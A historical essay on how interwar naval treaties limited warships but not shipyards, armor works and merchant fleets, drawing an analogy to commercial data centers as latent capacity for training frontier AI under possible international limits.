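# Merchant shipbuilding capacity as latent naval power, and commercial computing as latent capacity for frontier AI

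## What the naval treaties limited and what a merchant yard lacked for warship building

Between 1922 and 1936, the leading naval powers agreed by treaty to limit the number and size of their large warships and the size of the guns those ships carried. For most of the period they also stopped building battleships. They set no limit on the shipyards, steelworks and skilled workers that produced warships, or on the merchant fleets that might supply substitutes. A state could therefore obey every clause and still hold much of what it needed to build a larger navy later. Latent capacity is the civilian plant, labor and equipment that a state could turn to a restricted military or technical use.

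Commercial computing raises a similar question for artificial intelligence (AI). Companies use many of the specialized chips in their data centers to run finished AI models for customers, and many of the same chips could train new models. If governments agreed to limit the training of the most advanced models, known as frontier AI, a country with large commercial data centers would still have the means for a breakout. A breakout is a rapid move, open or secret, from observing a limit to exceeding it by a margin that matters. How closely the two cases resemble each other depends partly on how much of a warship an ordinary merchant yard could build.

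### What the treaties covered

The first treaty came out of a conference that opened in Washington in November 1921. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton 2022), a short history for the US Navy, traces it mainly to money, and also to voters who blamed the First World War in part on arms races. Charles Evans Hughes, the American Secretary of State, proposed at the opening session that nobody should build capital ships, the battleships and battlecruisers at the core of every large fleet, for at least ten years. In the speech, which the US Senate printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes 1921), he reported his naval experts' advice that capital-ship tonnage was a fair measure of a navy's relative strength, with smaller fighting craft in proportion. He also wanted to count ships under construction, according to how complete they were. A half-built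 battleship would therefore count toward a navy's strength, but an empty slip (the sloping berth on which workers build a hull before launch) would not.

The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty in February 1922. Of two later treaties signed in London, the first extended its limits and the second loosened them.

| | Washington, 1922 | London, 1930 | London, 1936 |
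|---|---|---|---|
| New capital ships | None before November 1931, with named exceptions | None from 1931 to 1936, with exceptions for France and Italy | Allowed |
| Largest capital ship | 35,000 tons, 16-inch guns | Unchanged | 35,000 tons, 14-inch guns (16-inch if any 1922 signatory stayed out) |
| Cap on total tonnage | Capital ships and aircraft carriers | Also cruisers, destroyers and submarines, for the United States, Britain and Japan | None |
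| Largest new cruiser | 10,000 tons, 8-inch guns | Unchanged | 8,000 tons, 6.1-inch guns, until 1943 |
| Home shipyards, workers, steel | No limit | No limit | No limit |

The 1922 treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Tonnage in these treaties meant a warship's weight when ready for sea, without fuel. The treaty also banned new capital ships, a halt often called the naval holiday, but it made exceptions. Britain could build two new ships, the United States could finish two already under construction, and France and Italy could begin replacements in 1927 and 1929. The 1930 treaty, which the naval-history website NavWeaps reproduces as *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction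 of Naval Armament*, extended the ban to the end of 1936. It also limited the three largest navies' total tonnage of smaller warships. For example, each could have 52,700 tons of submarines, and Japan could have 105,500 tons of destroyers while the other two could have 150,000 each.

The treaty system was breaking down by 1936. Japan had announced in 1934 that it would not renew, and only the United States, France and Britain, with most of its dominions and India, signed the new treaty. According to the naval-history site Naval Gazing (2019), the new treaty dropped the limits on total tonnage. It relied on advance notice instead. The text published by the New Zealand General Assembly, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* (1936), required each government to send the others its yearly building program and the main particulars of each ship, then wait four months before laying the keel.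 These particulars included details such as the ship's length and number of torpedo tubes, but nothing about plant, so a government could enlarge an armor mill or a gun factory without telling the others.

A few treaty provisions covered shore installations and shipyards. The 1922 signatories froze naval bases and repair facilities in certain Pacific possessions, which limited where fleets could operate but did not affect the yards at home. They also agreed that warships built for foreign customers had to meet the same size limits, and that a state at war could not take over a foreign warship under construction in its yards for its own navy. The treaty barred any peacetime preparation of merchant ships to mount weapons for conversion into warships, except stiffening their decks for guns of up to 6 inches.

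So the negotiators limited ships but not the means of building them. How much this mattered depends on what those means were and how many of them a country with a large merchant shipbuilding industry already had.

### From hull to fighting ship

The 1922 rules for scrapping warships provide a good list of what made a ship a warship. Within a few months, the owner had to make the ship unfit for military use by removing or destroying the guns, the revolving parts of the turrets, the machinery that worked them, the aiming instruments, the ammunition, the torpedoes and the radio. The owner also had to remove either the side armor and armored conning tower or the main engines. The empty hull could then wait about another year to be broken up. Apart from the radio and perhaps the engines, cargo ships never carried any of the items that had to be removed or destroyed first.

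Merchant industry was strongest in the first stage of warship construction, building the hull. Miller (2015), in *Planning and Profits*, a University of Glasgow thesis on the private firms that armed the Royal Navy between the wars, holds that virtually any yard in the merchant or passenger trade could build one. That is surely right for small and medium-sized ships, but a 35,000-ton battleship also needed a slip long and strong enough to carry it, which few builders of tramp steamers had reason to own.

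Armor was thick steel plate that specialist works forged and treated to resist shells. Shipyards did not normally make it, and as Miller points out, few could even attach it. The specialist works had other military customers. Beardmore's forge in Glasgow, for example, made plate for both battleships and light tanks.

Civilian and naval engineering partly overlapped in engines. A cargo ship needed modest power and low running costs, whereas a cruiser or destroyer needed very high power in a cramped space. But J. E. Thornycroft, whose yard built small craft for the Admiralty, wrote to *The Times* in 1933 that his firm had developed its water-tube boiler in the search for safer and faster boats, and that the navy later adopted it because it was efficient. Builders of fast passenger liners were much closer to naval practice than builders of coal carriers were.

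Guns and their mountings had the least in common with merchant work. A gun mounting is the machinery that carries, turns and loads a gun. For heavy guns it is a turret, an armored house that revolves with the guns inside it. The economic historian Clive Trebilcock, whom Miller cites, suggested that before 1914 the ability to build a revolving battleship turret was about as rare as the ability to build spacecraft seventy years later. Turrets and guns could account for some 40% of a warship's cost. Fire control, the instruments that measure the range to a moving target and calculate where to point the guns, was another specialized product that merchant ships didn't need.

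In the last stage, fitting out, workers install the engines, wiring, pipes, weapons and instruments after launch. On a major warship this meant thousands of purpose-made components, and very few yards had workers with the skills to install them. A merchant yard would have lacked these workers even if it had received every armor plate and turret. When the navy ordered several ships of one design, it usually spread them among yards many miles apart to finish them sooner, which ruled out mass production.

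### What the price difference measures

The John Brown shipyard at Clydebank, near Glasgow, built the cruiser *Southampton* in the mid-1930s for a little over £2 million. In 1936 the same yard built a cargo ship of similar size for £83,500.

By these figures, a cruiser cost about 25 times as much as a cargo ship. The £2 million included guns, armor and other equipment from outside suppliers. Miller found in the firm's cost books that John Brown's own portion was about £1.07 million, or about half the total. That portion alone was nearly 13 times the cost of a whole cargo ship, so a merchant yard lacked much more than gun turrets.

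Money is an imperfect measure of the work in a warship because the builders of the period ran a price-fixing ring, which Miller documents, and some of what the navy paid for ships and components was profit. Labor figures avoid part of this problem. The naval historian G. A. H. Gordon, on whom Miller draws, put the labor cost of a typical 8,000-ton cruiser at around twenty times that of a cargo vessel of equivalent size. Even a simple escort, a small ship for protecting convoys, took five times as many hours of work as its merchant equivalent. A merchant yard would therefore have to give up five cargo ships to free the hours for one escort of the same size, assuming its workers could do the job at all.

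Doubling the size of a cargo ship added comparatively little to its price, because most of the extra was plain steel and empty space. A warship's price rose more nearly in proportion to its size, because most of what filled the larger hull was also complicated. A battleship of the *King George V* class, at about 40,000 tons, was four to five times as large as a cruiser and, at £7.5 million, almost four times as expensive.

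For the same reason, merchant tonnage is a poor guide to a country's latent naval strength. *Warshipbuilding on the Clyde, 1889-1939* (Peebles, 1986) examines the accounts of shipbuilders on the river Clyde, Britain's most important private center of warship construction. Warships never exceeded 14.5% of the tonnage launched there in any peacetime year of the period. Yet Peebles thinks it likely that the few firms that built them accounted for upwards of 40% of the value of all Clyde work, since their merchant ships were also of the more expensive kinds. The tonnage figures are also in different units, because warship tons measure weight while merchant tons usually measure volume. An estimate of warship capacity that converts a country's merchant launches ton for ton will be far too high.

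### Output as a minimum

Thornycroft argued in his letter that every industrial company in 1930s Britain was a potential armaments works, since steel, chemicals and soldiers' boots were all materials of war. Lord Weir, who chaired a large engineering firm, agreed in print a week later that a list of armament works would have to include most of British industry. Both men had a business interest in blurring the distinction between arms makers and other firms, at a time when much of the public wanted to abolish the private arms trade. They were also right, in the sense that a long war draws on nearly every industry.

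The number of battleships that can be built depends on the bottleneck, the component or skill whose supply limits total output, so a long list of contributors is a poor guide to it. Miller uses bottlenecks to decide which firms mattered, as did the officials who planned British supply. Their 1933 survey named eleven firms for warship hulls, three for armor and one for turrets.

The reasoning fits in a line of arithmetic. Let H be the number of hulls a country can build in a year, A its yearly output of armor and a the armor in each ship, M its yearly output of mountings and m the mountings in each ship. Then

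ships per year = the smallest of H, A ÷ a, and M ÷ m.

Suppose, with invented round numbers, that a country has enough slips to build 6 battleship hulls a year. Its steelworks make 30,000 tons of armor a year, enough for 3 ships at 10,000 tons each. Its only turret works makes 6 turrets a year, enough for 2 ships at 3 turrets each. The country can therefore complete 2 battleships a year. If it doubles its slips, it can build 12 hulls a year but still complete only 2 battleships, because it still makes only 6 turrets.

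Doubling turret-making capacity instead would provide turrets for 4 ships, but output would rise only to 3 because armor would then be the limit. Fixing one shortage raises output only until another input becomes the limit, so an outsider who watches a single input, especially one as visible as slips, can easily overestimate or underestimate total output.

Stockpiled parts also affect how many ships a country can build. Over three years, the country in the example would make 18 turrets, enough for 6 battleships. If it started with 9 spare turrets, it would have 27, enough for 9 ships, and it would have just enough armor for those 9. A small stock of the scarcest part can therefore add more ships than a large investment in the most plentiful one. The scrapping rules negotiated in 1922 left some room for such stocks, since they let an owner take a ship's guns and turret parts ashore instead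 of destroying them.

The formula simplifies by assuming that only battleships used each input, but cruisers competed for the same gun makers and tanks for the same plate. It also assumes a fixed design. A navy short of turrets could choose ships that needed fewer of them, and a navy willing to do without armor and heavy guns could use yards that had never built a warship. Because of that last option, an estimate of latent capacity has to specify what kind of naval power the capacity was supposed to yield.

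### Three kinds of latent capacity

The first kind is a yard that can build proper warships. By Miller's count, about fifteen yards in Britain built ships of more than 1,000 tons for the Royal Navy or foreign navies between the wars. On the Clyde, according to Peebles, eight firms built virtually all the warships built in peacetime over half a century, with no more than seven active at any one time. Nearly all of these firms also built merchant ships, and the two trades were financially linked. At John Brown, naval contracts made up a sixth of the tonnage launched between the wars and half of the profits. Merchant orders could keep such a yard's slips and workforce occupied between naval ones, which is one way commercial shipbuilding preserved naval power. But no warship yard could deliver a cruiser or battleship faster than manufacturers supplied its armor and guns, and a capital ship took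 several years in any case.

Far more yards can build simple escorts and auxiliaries (the transports, tenders and supply ships that serve a fleet). These vessels carry little or no armor and only light guns, so they need hardly any of the scarcest inputs in the formula. The 1930 treaty set no limit on many of them, even as finished ships. A government could build any number of fighting vessels of up to 2,000 tons, provided they were designed for no more than 20 knots, carried no torpedoes and had no more than four guns above 3 inches, none of them above 6.1 inches. Because these ships were exempt, turning merchant yards over to them was not a breakout from the treaty.

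Habit and specification were more of an obstacle. Until the last months before war came in 1939, the Royal Navy ordered even its small ships from the recognized warship builders, to a standard that did not suit mass production. Merchant yards then took over building the smallest escort and support vessels. A merchant yard's usefulness to the navy depended partly on what standards the navy would accept.

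The remaining kind of latent capacity is the merchant fleet itself, rather than the yards that built it. A liner or a trawler already has a hull, engines and a crew, and needs only guns and places to mount them. The breakout time, from the decision to exceed a limit until the forbidden capability is usable, can therefore be much shorter than for a ship built from scratch. Stiffening the decks in peacetime, as the 1922 treaty allowed, shortens it further. The converted ship is lightly armed and unarmored, good for patrol and escort but hopeless against a cruiser. Britain armed fishing boats on the eve of the Second World War, the first of many wartime conversions.

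Aircraft carriers were a partial exception to that low ceiling. A carrier's striking power comes from its aircraft, which a different industry builds, so a converted hull can make a useful carrier without heavy turrets or thick side armor. The US Navy converted a collier, or coal-carrying ship, into its first carrier, the *Langley*, and recommissioned it in 1922, according to Somogyi and Blanton. The collier was a naval vessel, but a collier's hull is close to a merchant ship's. The 1922 Washington treaty capped each navy's total carrier tonnage but counted only carriers of more than 10,000 tons. The 1930 treaty extended the definition to carriers of any size.

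## Before the treaties: estimates of German yards in 1909 and the American yards of 1917–1918

No treaty limited the great navies before the First World War, but governments were trying to estimate how many warships a rival's industry could build and how soon. In 1909 the British Admiralty, the department that ran the Royal Navy, concluded that Germany had the industrial capacity to match Britain's output and had secretly begun to use it. In 1917 the United States government was open about the ships it wanted, but nobody was sure how quickly American yards could build them.

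### What British officers saw in Germany

Britain measured its safety by the two-power standard, under which it had to have more modern battleships and battlecruisers than the next two navies together. By 1909 "modern" meant dreadnoughts, the larger type of ship that began with HMS *Dreadnought*. The standard was easier to keep because British yards were the fastest in the world. If a rival ordered extra ships, Britain could order still more and finish them first. Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* traces the reports that weakened confidence in this advantage between 1905 and 1908.

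The Naval Intelligence Department received only £500 a year for secret work, so it relied on published material and on the naval attachés in Berlin, who toured the yards openly. In September 1905 the attaché Reginald Allenby estimated that four private yards could start five of the largest battleships at once and deliver ten within five years. A month later Britain began the *Dreadnought*, a ship too large for many of the slips he had counted. His successor, Philip Dumas, toured the yards again and reported in October 1906 that at full capacity they could build nine battleships, three battlecruisers, 34 small cruisers and 99 destroyers in two years and nine months. He estimated that if the German government wanted speed instead, six yards could each finish an 18,000-ton battleship in two years.

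These estimates caused little alarm in London, because heavy guns and their mountings took longer to make than hulls. The department therefore watched Krupp, whose works at Essen supplied most of the German navy's heavy guns. Krupp often let in foreign officers, who could easily see the construction, since the plant grew by about five acres a year between 1903 and 1908. In August 1907 Dumas learned that Krupp was building two new workshops, each of 22,000 square meters, solely for German government orders. H. H. Mulliner, the manager of a British gun works, had already told the Admiralty much the same. But he stood to gain from naval orders, so the Controller of the Navy wanted independent confirmation.

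In July 1908 Captain Slade, the director of naval intelligence, wrote that only the supply of guns and mountings had limited German warship output, and that Krupp's new shops would soon supply them as fast as the yards could build hulls. He estimated that Germany could then lay down eight or nine battleships a year and complete each in two and a half to three years. Two months earlier the Admiralty had put Britain's maximum at six a year, each taking two years.

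Even this did not start a crisis. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament that the Admiralty had known about the new plant since the winter of 1907–8 (Hansard, 1909). Germany had enlarged its building program by law in 1908 and needed a bigger industry to carry it out. McKenna had seen no sign then that Germany meant to build ahead of the dates set by law.

### Why early orders mattered

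The German navy normally placed each year's contracts from 1 April, following a published timetable. A foreign observer could estimate when the ships would be finished by counting the contracts, watching for the keels to be laid and adding about three years. But much of the work on a battleship was done away from the slip, in rolling mills and gun shops. If a yard gathered steel and Krupp started on the gun mountings before the official contract, the yard could assemble the ship faster after laying the keel, and an observer who timed the work from the keel-laying would miss the earlier months.

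Slade saw that this would shorten Britain's response window, the time other parties have to detect a breakout and answer it before it succeeds. He calculated that Germany had started the early ships six months before the financial year began, and about fourteen months before Britain would place its own orders for that year. British planners had relied on Germany's timetable much as they might have relied on a treaty limit, although no treaty bound Germany.

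As an example based on his dates, suppose Germany orders a battleship in April and takes 36 months to build it, while Britain orders one the following December and takes 24. The British ship is ready four months before the German one. Now suppose the German yard secretly starts six months early and also needs only 24 months, close to what Slade feared. The German ship is then ready 14 months before the British one. Six months of that 18-month change come from the secret start, and the other 12 come from the assumption that German yards could build as fast as British ones.

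The reports of early orders were reliable. On 13 October 1908 a Berlin newspaper announced that Germany had already awarded two battleship contracts for 1909. The new attaché, Herbert Heath, confirmed it, and in November he reported that preparation of the material had begun, months before any money should have been available. The Admiralty then turned to Sir Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer and a director of the arms firm Vickers. In February 1909 he visited a Hamburg yard and saw no unexpected warship, but the plating shop looked too busy for the orders on the yard's books. The Schichau yard at Danzig refused to let him in, so he walked out onto the ice in front of it. From there he saw that the yard had launched a small cruiser, apparently early, and had begun a battleship keel on the empty slip.

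Other evidence was weaker than it looked. Dawson reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel for the second half of 1909, about as much as all the main British arms firms used in a year. Nickel went into armor and heavy guns, so such large purchases suggested large output. But they would also have fitted the program that Germany had openly enlarged in 1908. Heath thought that Schichau kept him out to hide early work, though a yard may have other reasons for turning away a foreign officer. Dawson's firm, like Mulliner's, stood to gain from new British orders. Seligmann presumes that the Admiralty trusted Dawson because of his naval background.

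### Thirteen, seventeen or twenty-one

McKenna presented his estimates to the House of Commons on 16 March 1909. According to a wire report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive, he said that Germany would complete thirteen dreadnoughts by 1911 instead of nine, and possibly four more by April 1912. The Spectator (1909) reported that week that Arthur Balfour, the leader of the Opposition, expected Germany to have thirteen even earlier, in December 1910, when Britain would have ten. A letter in The Spectator (1909) a week later attributed to him the claim that Germany might have 21 in 1912.

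| German dreadnoughts | For | Who gave the number | What it assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Spring 1912 | Earlier British calculations | Germany kept to its timetable |
| 17 | April 1912 | McKenna, as a possibility | One year's ships came early |
| 21 | 1912 | Balfour, as a possibility | The next year's ships came early too |
| 10 | Spring 1912 | Actual number | |

The assumption behind the 21 comes from a private letter by Sir Alfred Winsloe, an admiral on the Admiralty's board, who reached the same total. He wrote that Germany would have 17 by April 1912 and could have 21 if it did the same again the following year.

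The British government had ordered two dreadnoughts the year before. It now asked for four, with power to order four more if necessary, and crowds took up the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait." Ministers also wanted authority to order armor, guns and mountings in advance, the practice they suspected Germany of. In July they decided to build all eight.

By then McKenna had publicly amended his forecast, on 29 March. In Hansard (1911) the MP Robert Harcourt asked whether this meant the Admiralty had accepted Germany's assurance that it would have no more than thirteen ships in 1912 and, if so, why Britain had gone on to build for a total of twenty instead of sixteen. McKenna answered that the explanation was too long for a parliamentary reply. Germany had only ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912, and did not reach 21 until after war broke out in 1914.

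### Sincere and mistaken

Because the result was so far from the forecast, many historians have doubted the intelligence or the people who used it. David Lloyd George, who opposed the larger program in the cabinet, dismissed the reports at the time as "contractors' gossip". A. J. A. Morris later wrote that the fears rested on assumption and suspicion. Nicholas Lambert has argued more generally that the prewar Admiralty exploited public fear of Germany for political and budgetary advantage.

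Seligmann's reply relies first on an admission by the German navy minister, Alfred von Tirpitz, that confirms the central report. At the end of March 1909, Tirpitz admitted in the German parliament that his office had promised two of the year's contracts the previous autumn, one to Schichau and one to Blohm und Voss in Hamburg. The ships were the battleship *Oldenburg* and the battlecruiser *Goeben*.

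Seligmann argues that British officials sincerely believed in the German acceleration. McKenna had come to the Admiralty as an opponent of naval spending, yet he risked his career for the larger program. The admirals on the board signed a statement in January 1909 vouching for the acceleration, and let it be known that they would resign if the government ignored them. An internal Admiralty handbook still treated the early contracts as fact in 1913, after the campaign for more ships was over. The argument is weakest for Sir John Fisher, the navy's professional head, who Seligmann concedes said whatever suited the moment, but it is convincing for the others. Even so, Seligmann thinks they consistently interpreted the evidence in the most alarming way.

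Their error about capacity was to think that German yards could build a battleship in little more than two years. Large ships actually took 36 to 40 months. The German navy changed designs in haste and inspected important parts late, and the group of firms with a near-monopoly on its armor seldom delivered on time. Slade was right to look for a bottleneck, but he watched the guns when the slow component was armor. Even the forecast of thirteen ships, which assumed no secret orders, was three too high.

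The error about intent was to infer from the early contracts that Germany wanted the ships early. Tirpitz said he had wanted a better price and Schichau had started work to avoid dismissing its men. In August 1908, before the alarm began, Dumas had told Fisher that the yards were short of work and that the early start was mainly a business matter. The Admiralty gave the official completion date for both ships in Hansard (1910) as 8 April 1912, three years after the formal contracts. Neither ship entered service early. This supports Tirpitz's account but does not prove it, because late armor would have delayed the ships whatever he intended.

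Better information about armor deliveries would have corrected the mistake about capacity. Intent was harder to judge, since a government can change its mind after an observer has read it correctly. Gerald Spicer, a clerk at the Foreign Office, thought the important question was "what they can do when the need arises." British planners asked that question about German yards again in the 1930s. A government that plans for what its rival can build will seldom be surprised, but it will sometimes pay for ships to match a fleet that the rival is not building.

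### Hog Island and the merchant emergency

The United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. Submarines were then sinking merchant ships about four times as fast as the industry was building them, according to *Destroyer Program* (1920), a history by the Bureau of Construction and Repair, the Navy's ship-design office. The government needed the same yards to build cargo ships to replace the losses and destroyers to hunt the submarines.

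*Shipbuilding and the Wilson Administration* (Williams, 1989) describes how the merchant program began with months of personal quarrels, an impractical plan for a large fleet of wooden steamers, and a president slow to decide between the factions. In late July Woodrow Wilson appointed new officials, who took over every unfinished steel hull in the country and planned "fabricated" yards to assemble standard ships from parts made in factories elsewhere.

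Hog Island, near Philadelphia, was the most ambitious of these. The Pennsylvania Newspaper Archive's *Chronology of a Modern Miracle* (1919) gives the main dates. On 13 September 1917 the builders signed a contract for a fifty-slip yard and 180 ships. They started work on the site a week later, laid the first keel on 12 February 1918 after a very hard winter, and launched the first ship, the *Quistconck*, on 5 August. It was a plain cargo ship 390 feet long with four holds. The earliest deliveries in the Shipbuilding History list date from December 1918, fifteen months after the contract. The Armistice had ended the fighting on 11 November. By 30 May 1919 the yard had launched 34 ships and delivered 22.

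Charles Schwab, who had directed the government's shipbuilding corporation, nevertheless called Hog Island the greatest single factor in ending the war because of its effect on German morale. A yard of that size may have discouraged the Germans before it delivered any ships, but Schwab was praising his own program, and the newspaper printed no German evidence for his claim.

Most of the steel ships launched in early 1918 had been ordered by private owners and then requisitioned by the government. From January to May, American yards launched 115 requisitioned steel ships and only 31 that the government had ordered itself, according to the monthly totals in MDWiki's *List of ship launches in 1918*. Launches of government-ordered ships did not match those of requisitioned ships until June. The wooden ship program did worse. The government contracted for more than 1,000 wooden ships and barges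 and received 589, according to the Naval Marine Archive's *Wooden Ships and Barges*. Most of the wooden shipyards existed only for the emergency, and some never finished a ship.

### Destroyers from old yards and new

In the ten years before the war, American yards built an average of only six destroyers a year, and each took about 25 months. Only about 2,700 highly skilled men did this work. *Navy-After-Next Contingency Producible Corvette* (McCarton and Garzke, 2004), a US Navy study of emergency shipbuilding, recounts that the Navy sought bids for 74 destroyers in March 1917 and received offers for 24, all from yards that had built destroyers before. In April the Navy approached yards without warship experience, but none made an offer because they were full of merchant orders, which paid better and looked easier. Merchant work had sustained these yards and their workers, but in 1917 it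 also left them with little room for warships.

To make room for destroyers, the government largely stopped work on battleships and cruisers, claimed priority on up to 70% of the capacity of the five principal yards, and used wartime powers to put naval orders ahead of private contracts. Reduction gears, which let a fast turbine drive a slower propeller, were the scarcest parts, but boilers and turbines were also in short supply. The government paid for factories to make these parts, and the Navy or its contractors built or enlarged plants in several states. The Navy had ordered 270 destroyers by January 1918, and it ordered three more in July.

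Some officers wanted a smaller, slower destroyer that inexperienced yards could build in quantity. The Navy's design and engineering offices objected that the yards would have to retrain and re-equip first, and that repeating the existing design would be quicker. In July 1917 the offices predicted 40 to 50 new destroyers by January 1919, and the yards delivered 51. This forecast, by officials who worked with the builders daily, was far more accurate than the Admiralty's forecast of German yards from outside. The Bureau of Construction and Repair later admitted that other early estimates had been too optimistic.

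When the fighting stopped, the yards had delivered 38 destroyers of the war program. The Fore River yard at Quincy, Massachusetts, had built 16 of them, and five other yards with destroyer experience had built the rest. These ships took just under ten months from keel to delivery, about half the prewar average. The haste led to defects. An officer who took over the *Little*, one of the first, recalled leaky seams, loose rivets and a bushel of nuts and bolts from inside the pipes.

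The most important new destroyer yard was at Squantum, near Quincy, where the Fore River company began work on a marsh in October 1917, the month the Navy ordered 150 destroyers. The yard laid its first keels in April 1918 and delivered its first ship, the *Delphy*, in late November, after the Armistice. The experienced yards had not delivered any of their share of the order by the Armistice either. Squantum went from bare marsh to finished destroyer in less than 14 months, and from contract to first delivery faster than any other builder in the program. That record is better than McCarton and Garzke's conclusion that building new yards has not been a successful way to add warships quickly would suggest. But Squantum also had advantages that most new yards lack. Experienced men from Quincy ran the work, and the parent company supplied the boilers and turbines from purpose-built plants.

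The Mare Island Navy Yard in California provided an unusually clear example of what the Admiralty had feared in 1909. It launched the destroyer *Ward* 17 days after laying the keel, but workers had driven 183,000 rivets, more than half the hull's total, before the keel was laid. The yard's fourteen destroyers took an average of 17 months each.

### Ford's Eagle boats

The Navy also designed a much simpler ship, the Eagle boat. This 200-foot submarine hunter of about 600 tons had flat plates and straight lines so that factory workers could build it. The smaller shipyards had no room, so in January 1918 the Navy ordered 100 from the Ford Motor Company, which had never built a ship. Henry Ford promised the first by mid-July, 10 more in August, 20 in September and 25 each month after that.

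Ford's company designed and built an assembly plant on the River Rouge, near Detroit, in under five months, and laid the first keel on 7 May. The workers stood on ladders and bolted the plates together with short wrenches, which left gaps. Metal shavings got into the gaps, the rivets didn't close them, and the first boats leaked. The Navy's inspector asked Ford to do as little welding as possible on watertight walls because the welders were inexperienced.

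Riveting improved with practice, but fitting out remained slow. Ford had expected the boats to leave the assembly line ready for service, as cars did. Instead, they needed an average of 4.7 months after launch to be fitted with turbines, boilers, pipes, wiring and guns, longer than the four months spent on the hull. Only a few men could work in the cramped interiors at once, so adding workers helped little. Ford later launched one boat in twelve days and presented this as normal, but it had done so only by taking nearly every worker off the other boats.

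The Navy had raised its order to 112, including 12 for Italy. Three boats were in commission at the Armistice and four more by the end of November. According to NavSource, an online archive of naval photographs, the Navy then cut the order to 60 and commissioned the remaining 53 in 1919.

The builders can be compared using McCarton and Garzke's count of finished ships and the order lists of the Bureau of Construction and Repair. The experienced yards include large extensions that the government helped pay for.

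| Builder | Ordered | Delivered by 11 November 1918 | Delivered later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven yards with destroyer experience | 234 destroyers | 38 | 190 |
| Squantum (new) | 35 destroyers | 0 | 35 |
| Two navy yards new to destroyers | 4 destroyers | 0 | 4 |
| Ford (new) | 112 Eagle boats | 3 | 57 |
| Hog Island (new) | 180 cargo ships | 0 | 22 by 30 May 1919 |

New yards could therefore produce ships, but a government that started one in an emergency had to expect to wait a year or more for useful numbers. Whether that was too long depended on how long the war lasted. Ten days before the Armistice, the Navy expected about 13 destroyers a month through 1919. Many people assumed the fighting would last into that summer, and if it had, building the new plants would have looked farsighted. Instead the war ended, and the yards kept delivering destroyers until August 1922. By 1920 the Navy,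 once short of destroyers, had more of them for the size of its battle fleet than any other navy.

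## The conferences of 1921–1927 and the question of yards, industry and merchant fleets

The negotiators of the 1920s knew that limiting warships did not limit the means of building them. They argued about this at Washington in 1921, when the British warned that a long halt in construction would ruin the makers of armor and heavy guns. At Geneva from 1926, French delegates wanted any limit on armed forces to account for industry and population. In 1927, also at Geneva, American delegates objected that Britain could turn merchant ships into cruisers.

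### The ten-year halt and the armor makers

The British admirals accepted most of the plan that Hughes announced on 12 November 1921, but they opposed its ten-year halt in building capital ships. *Decline of the Dreadnought*, a dissertation by Gamble (1993), traces the dispute through cables between London and the British delegation. Admiral David Beatty, the navy's professional head, wrote that Britain had already had a five-year holiday from building such ships, because its yards had put anti-submarine vessels ahead of heavy ships during the war, and that this had almost ruined the armament firms. He argued that another ten years would force the government to subsidize the firms, which would defeat the purpose of saving money, and that "a hectic period of feverish building" would follow the halt.

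Beatty's staff argued in a memorandum that after ten idle years, a government replacing its old ships would have to revive decayed armor mills and gun factories at great cost. It might then build as many as six ships at a time for six or seven years. The staff recommended low, steady building instead. They thought this would also make rivals less suspicious, because a country that kept two docks always busy would have less capacity to build warships than one that used six docks for seven years out of twenty.

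The arithmetic supports the naval staff's argument. A country that used two docks for 20 years would get 40 dock-years of work, and one that used six docks for seven years would get 42. Both could build about the same fleet, but the second would own three times as many docks, with armor and gun plant to match, and could use them all in an emergency. Allowing a few battleships might therefore have left the world with less latent capacity than a ban followed by a rush to build. But this would have worked only if governments had let the spare docks close, which the proposal did not require. The naval staff and the Board of Trade wanted to keep a large private shipbuilding industry so that firms would compete for orders.

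The admirals' best evidence was the replacement schedule in the American plan. It required Britain to lay down fourteen capital ships between 1932 and 1934, and the three largest navies together to begin 27 within two years. Beatty told the delegation that Britain could not build fourteen at once even in 1921, before the halt had closed any plant. After consulting the main manufacturers, the Admiralty recommended two ships every three years. At that rate, Britain would take about 22 years to replace a fleet of fifteen.

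The manufacturers also protested in public. The Admiralty told contractors on the Clyde that it would accept no further liability for new warships, according to the November cables in Papers Past's *Disarmament*. Beardmore, the Glasgow armor maker, then ordered the closure of its Parkhead steelworks, which had relit its furnaces only a few days earlier. Papers Past's *Down Tools* reported that 3,000 workers were immediately affected. Steel firms in Sheffield, the center of English armor and gun making, said only constant practice kept the quality of their work high, and a long stoppage would leave the country seriously weakened when it had to start again.

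The Sheffield firms stood to lose orders, as Mulliner had in 1909, but they were probably right that the work took practice. Ford's Eagle boats had recently leaked because the workers who built them, though willing, lacked it. Schwab, whose Bethlehem Steel was a large American arms maker, took the opposite position in New York. He told a dinner in honor of Marshal Foch that if the conference brought disarmament and permanent peace, he would gladly see his company's war machinery at the bottom of the ocean.

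### Why the Americans wanted a full stop

The American delegation regarded a complete halt to building, including replacements, as essential to its plan, according to the cables in Papers Past. It opposed any change to the ratio between the fleets because an exception for one country would lead the others to demand their own, and competition would begin again. The same reasoning applied to replacement ships.

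Lloyd George, by then Prime Minister, agreed with the Americans rather than with his own admirals. He cabled on 15 November that the great merit of the holiday was that it would completely stop capital-ship building for ten years, so nobody could make the existing fleets obsolete by building better ships. He thought this outweighed the inconvenience of a sudden expansion at the end, and he would rather subsidize the necessary plant than spoil the effect by building new battleships.

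Arthur Balfour, the Opposition leader of 1909, now headed the British delegation. He replied that subsidies would be expensive and that later governments might stop paying them. He added that other countries might nationalize their warship plant and so keep a superior ability to build. This last objection was more serious than the cost. If every country's armor mills decayed at the same rate, a breakout would become slower for all of them, but a state that maintained its mills at public expense could build faster than its rivals without having broken the treaty.

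At the end of November, the Admiralty told the Cabinet that expanding the industry after a long dormant period would require about £30 million for armor plant, and that subsidies for slips, armor and gun mountings would cost £5–6 million a year. *The Royal Navy, 1922-1930* (DesRosiers, 1966) cites a 1923 estimate by Leopold Amery, the minister in charge of the navy, that the treaty was saving Britain £15–20 million a year.

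Over ten years, the subsidies and new plant would have cost £80–90 million and the savings would have been £150–200 million, so Lloyd George's solution was affordable. It is less clear whether it was cheaper than the Admiralty's slow program, because much of the saving came from canceling a far larger program, under which Britain had planned to begin four very large ships in 1921 and more later.

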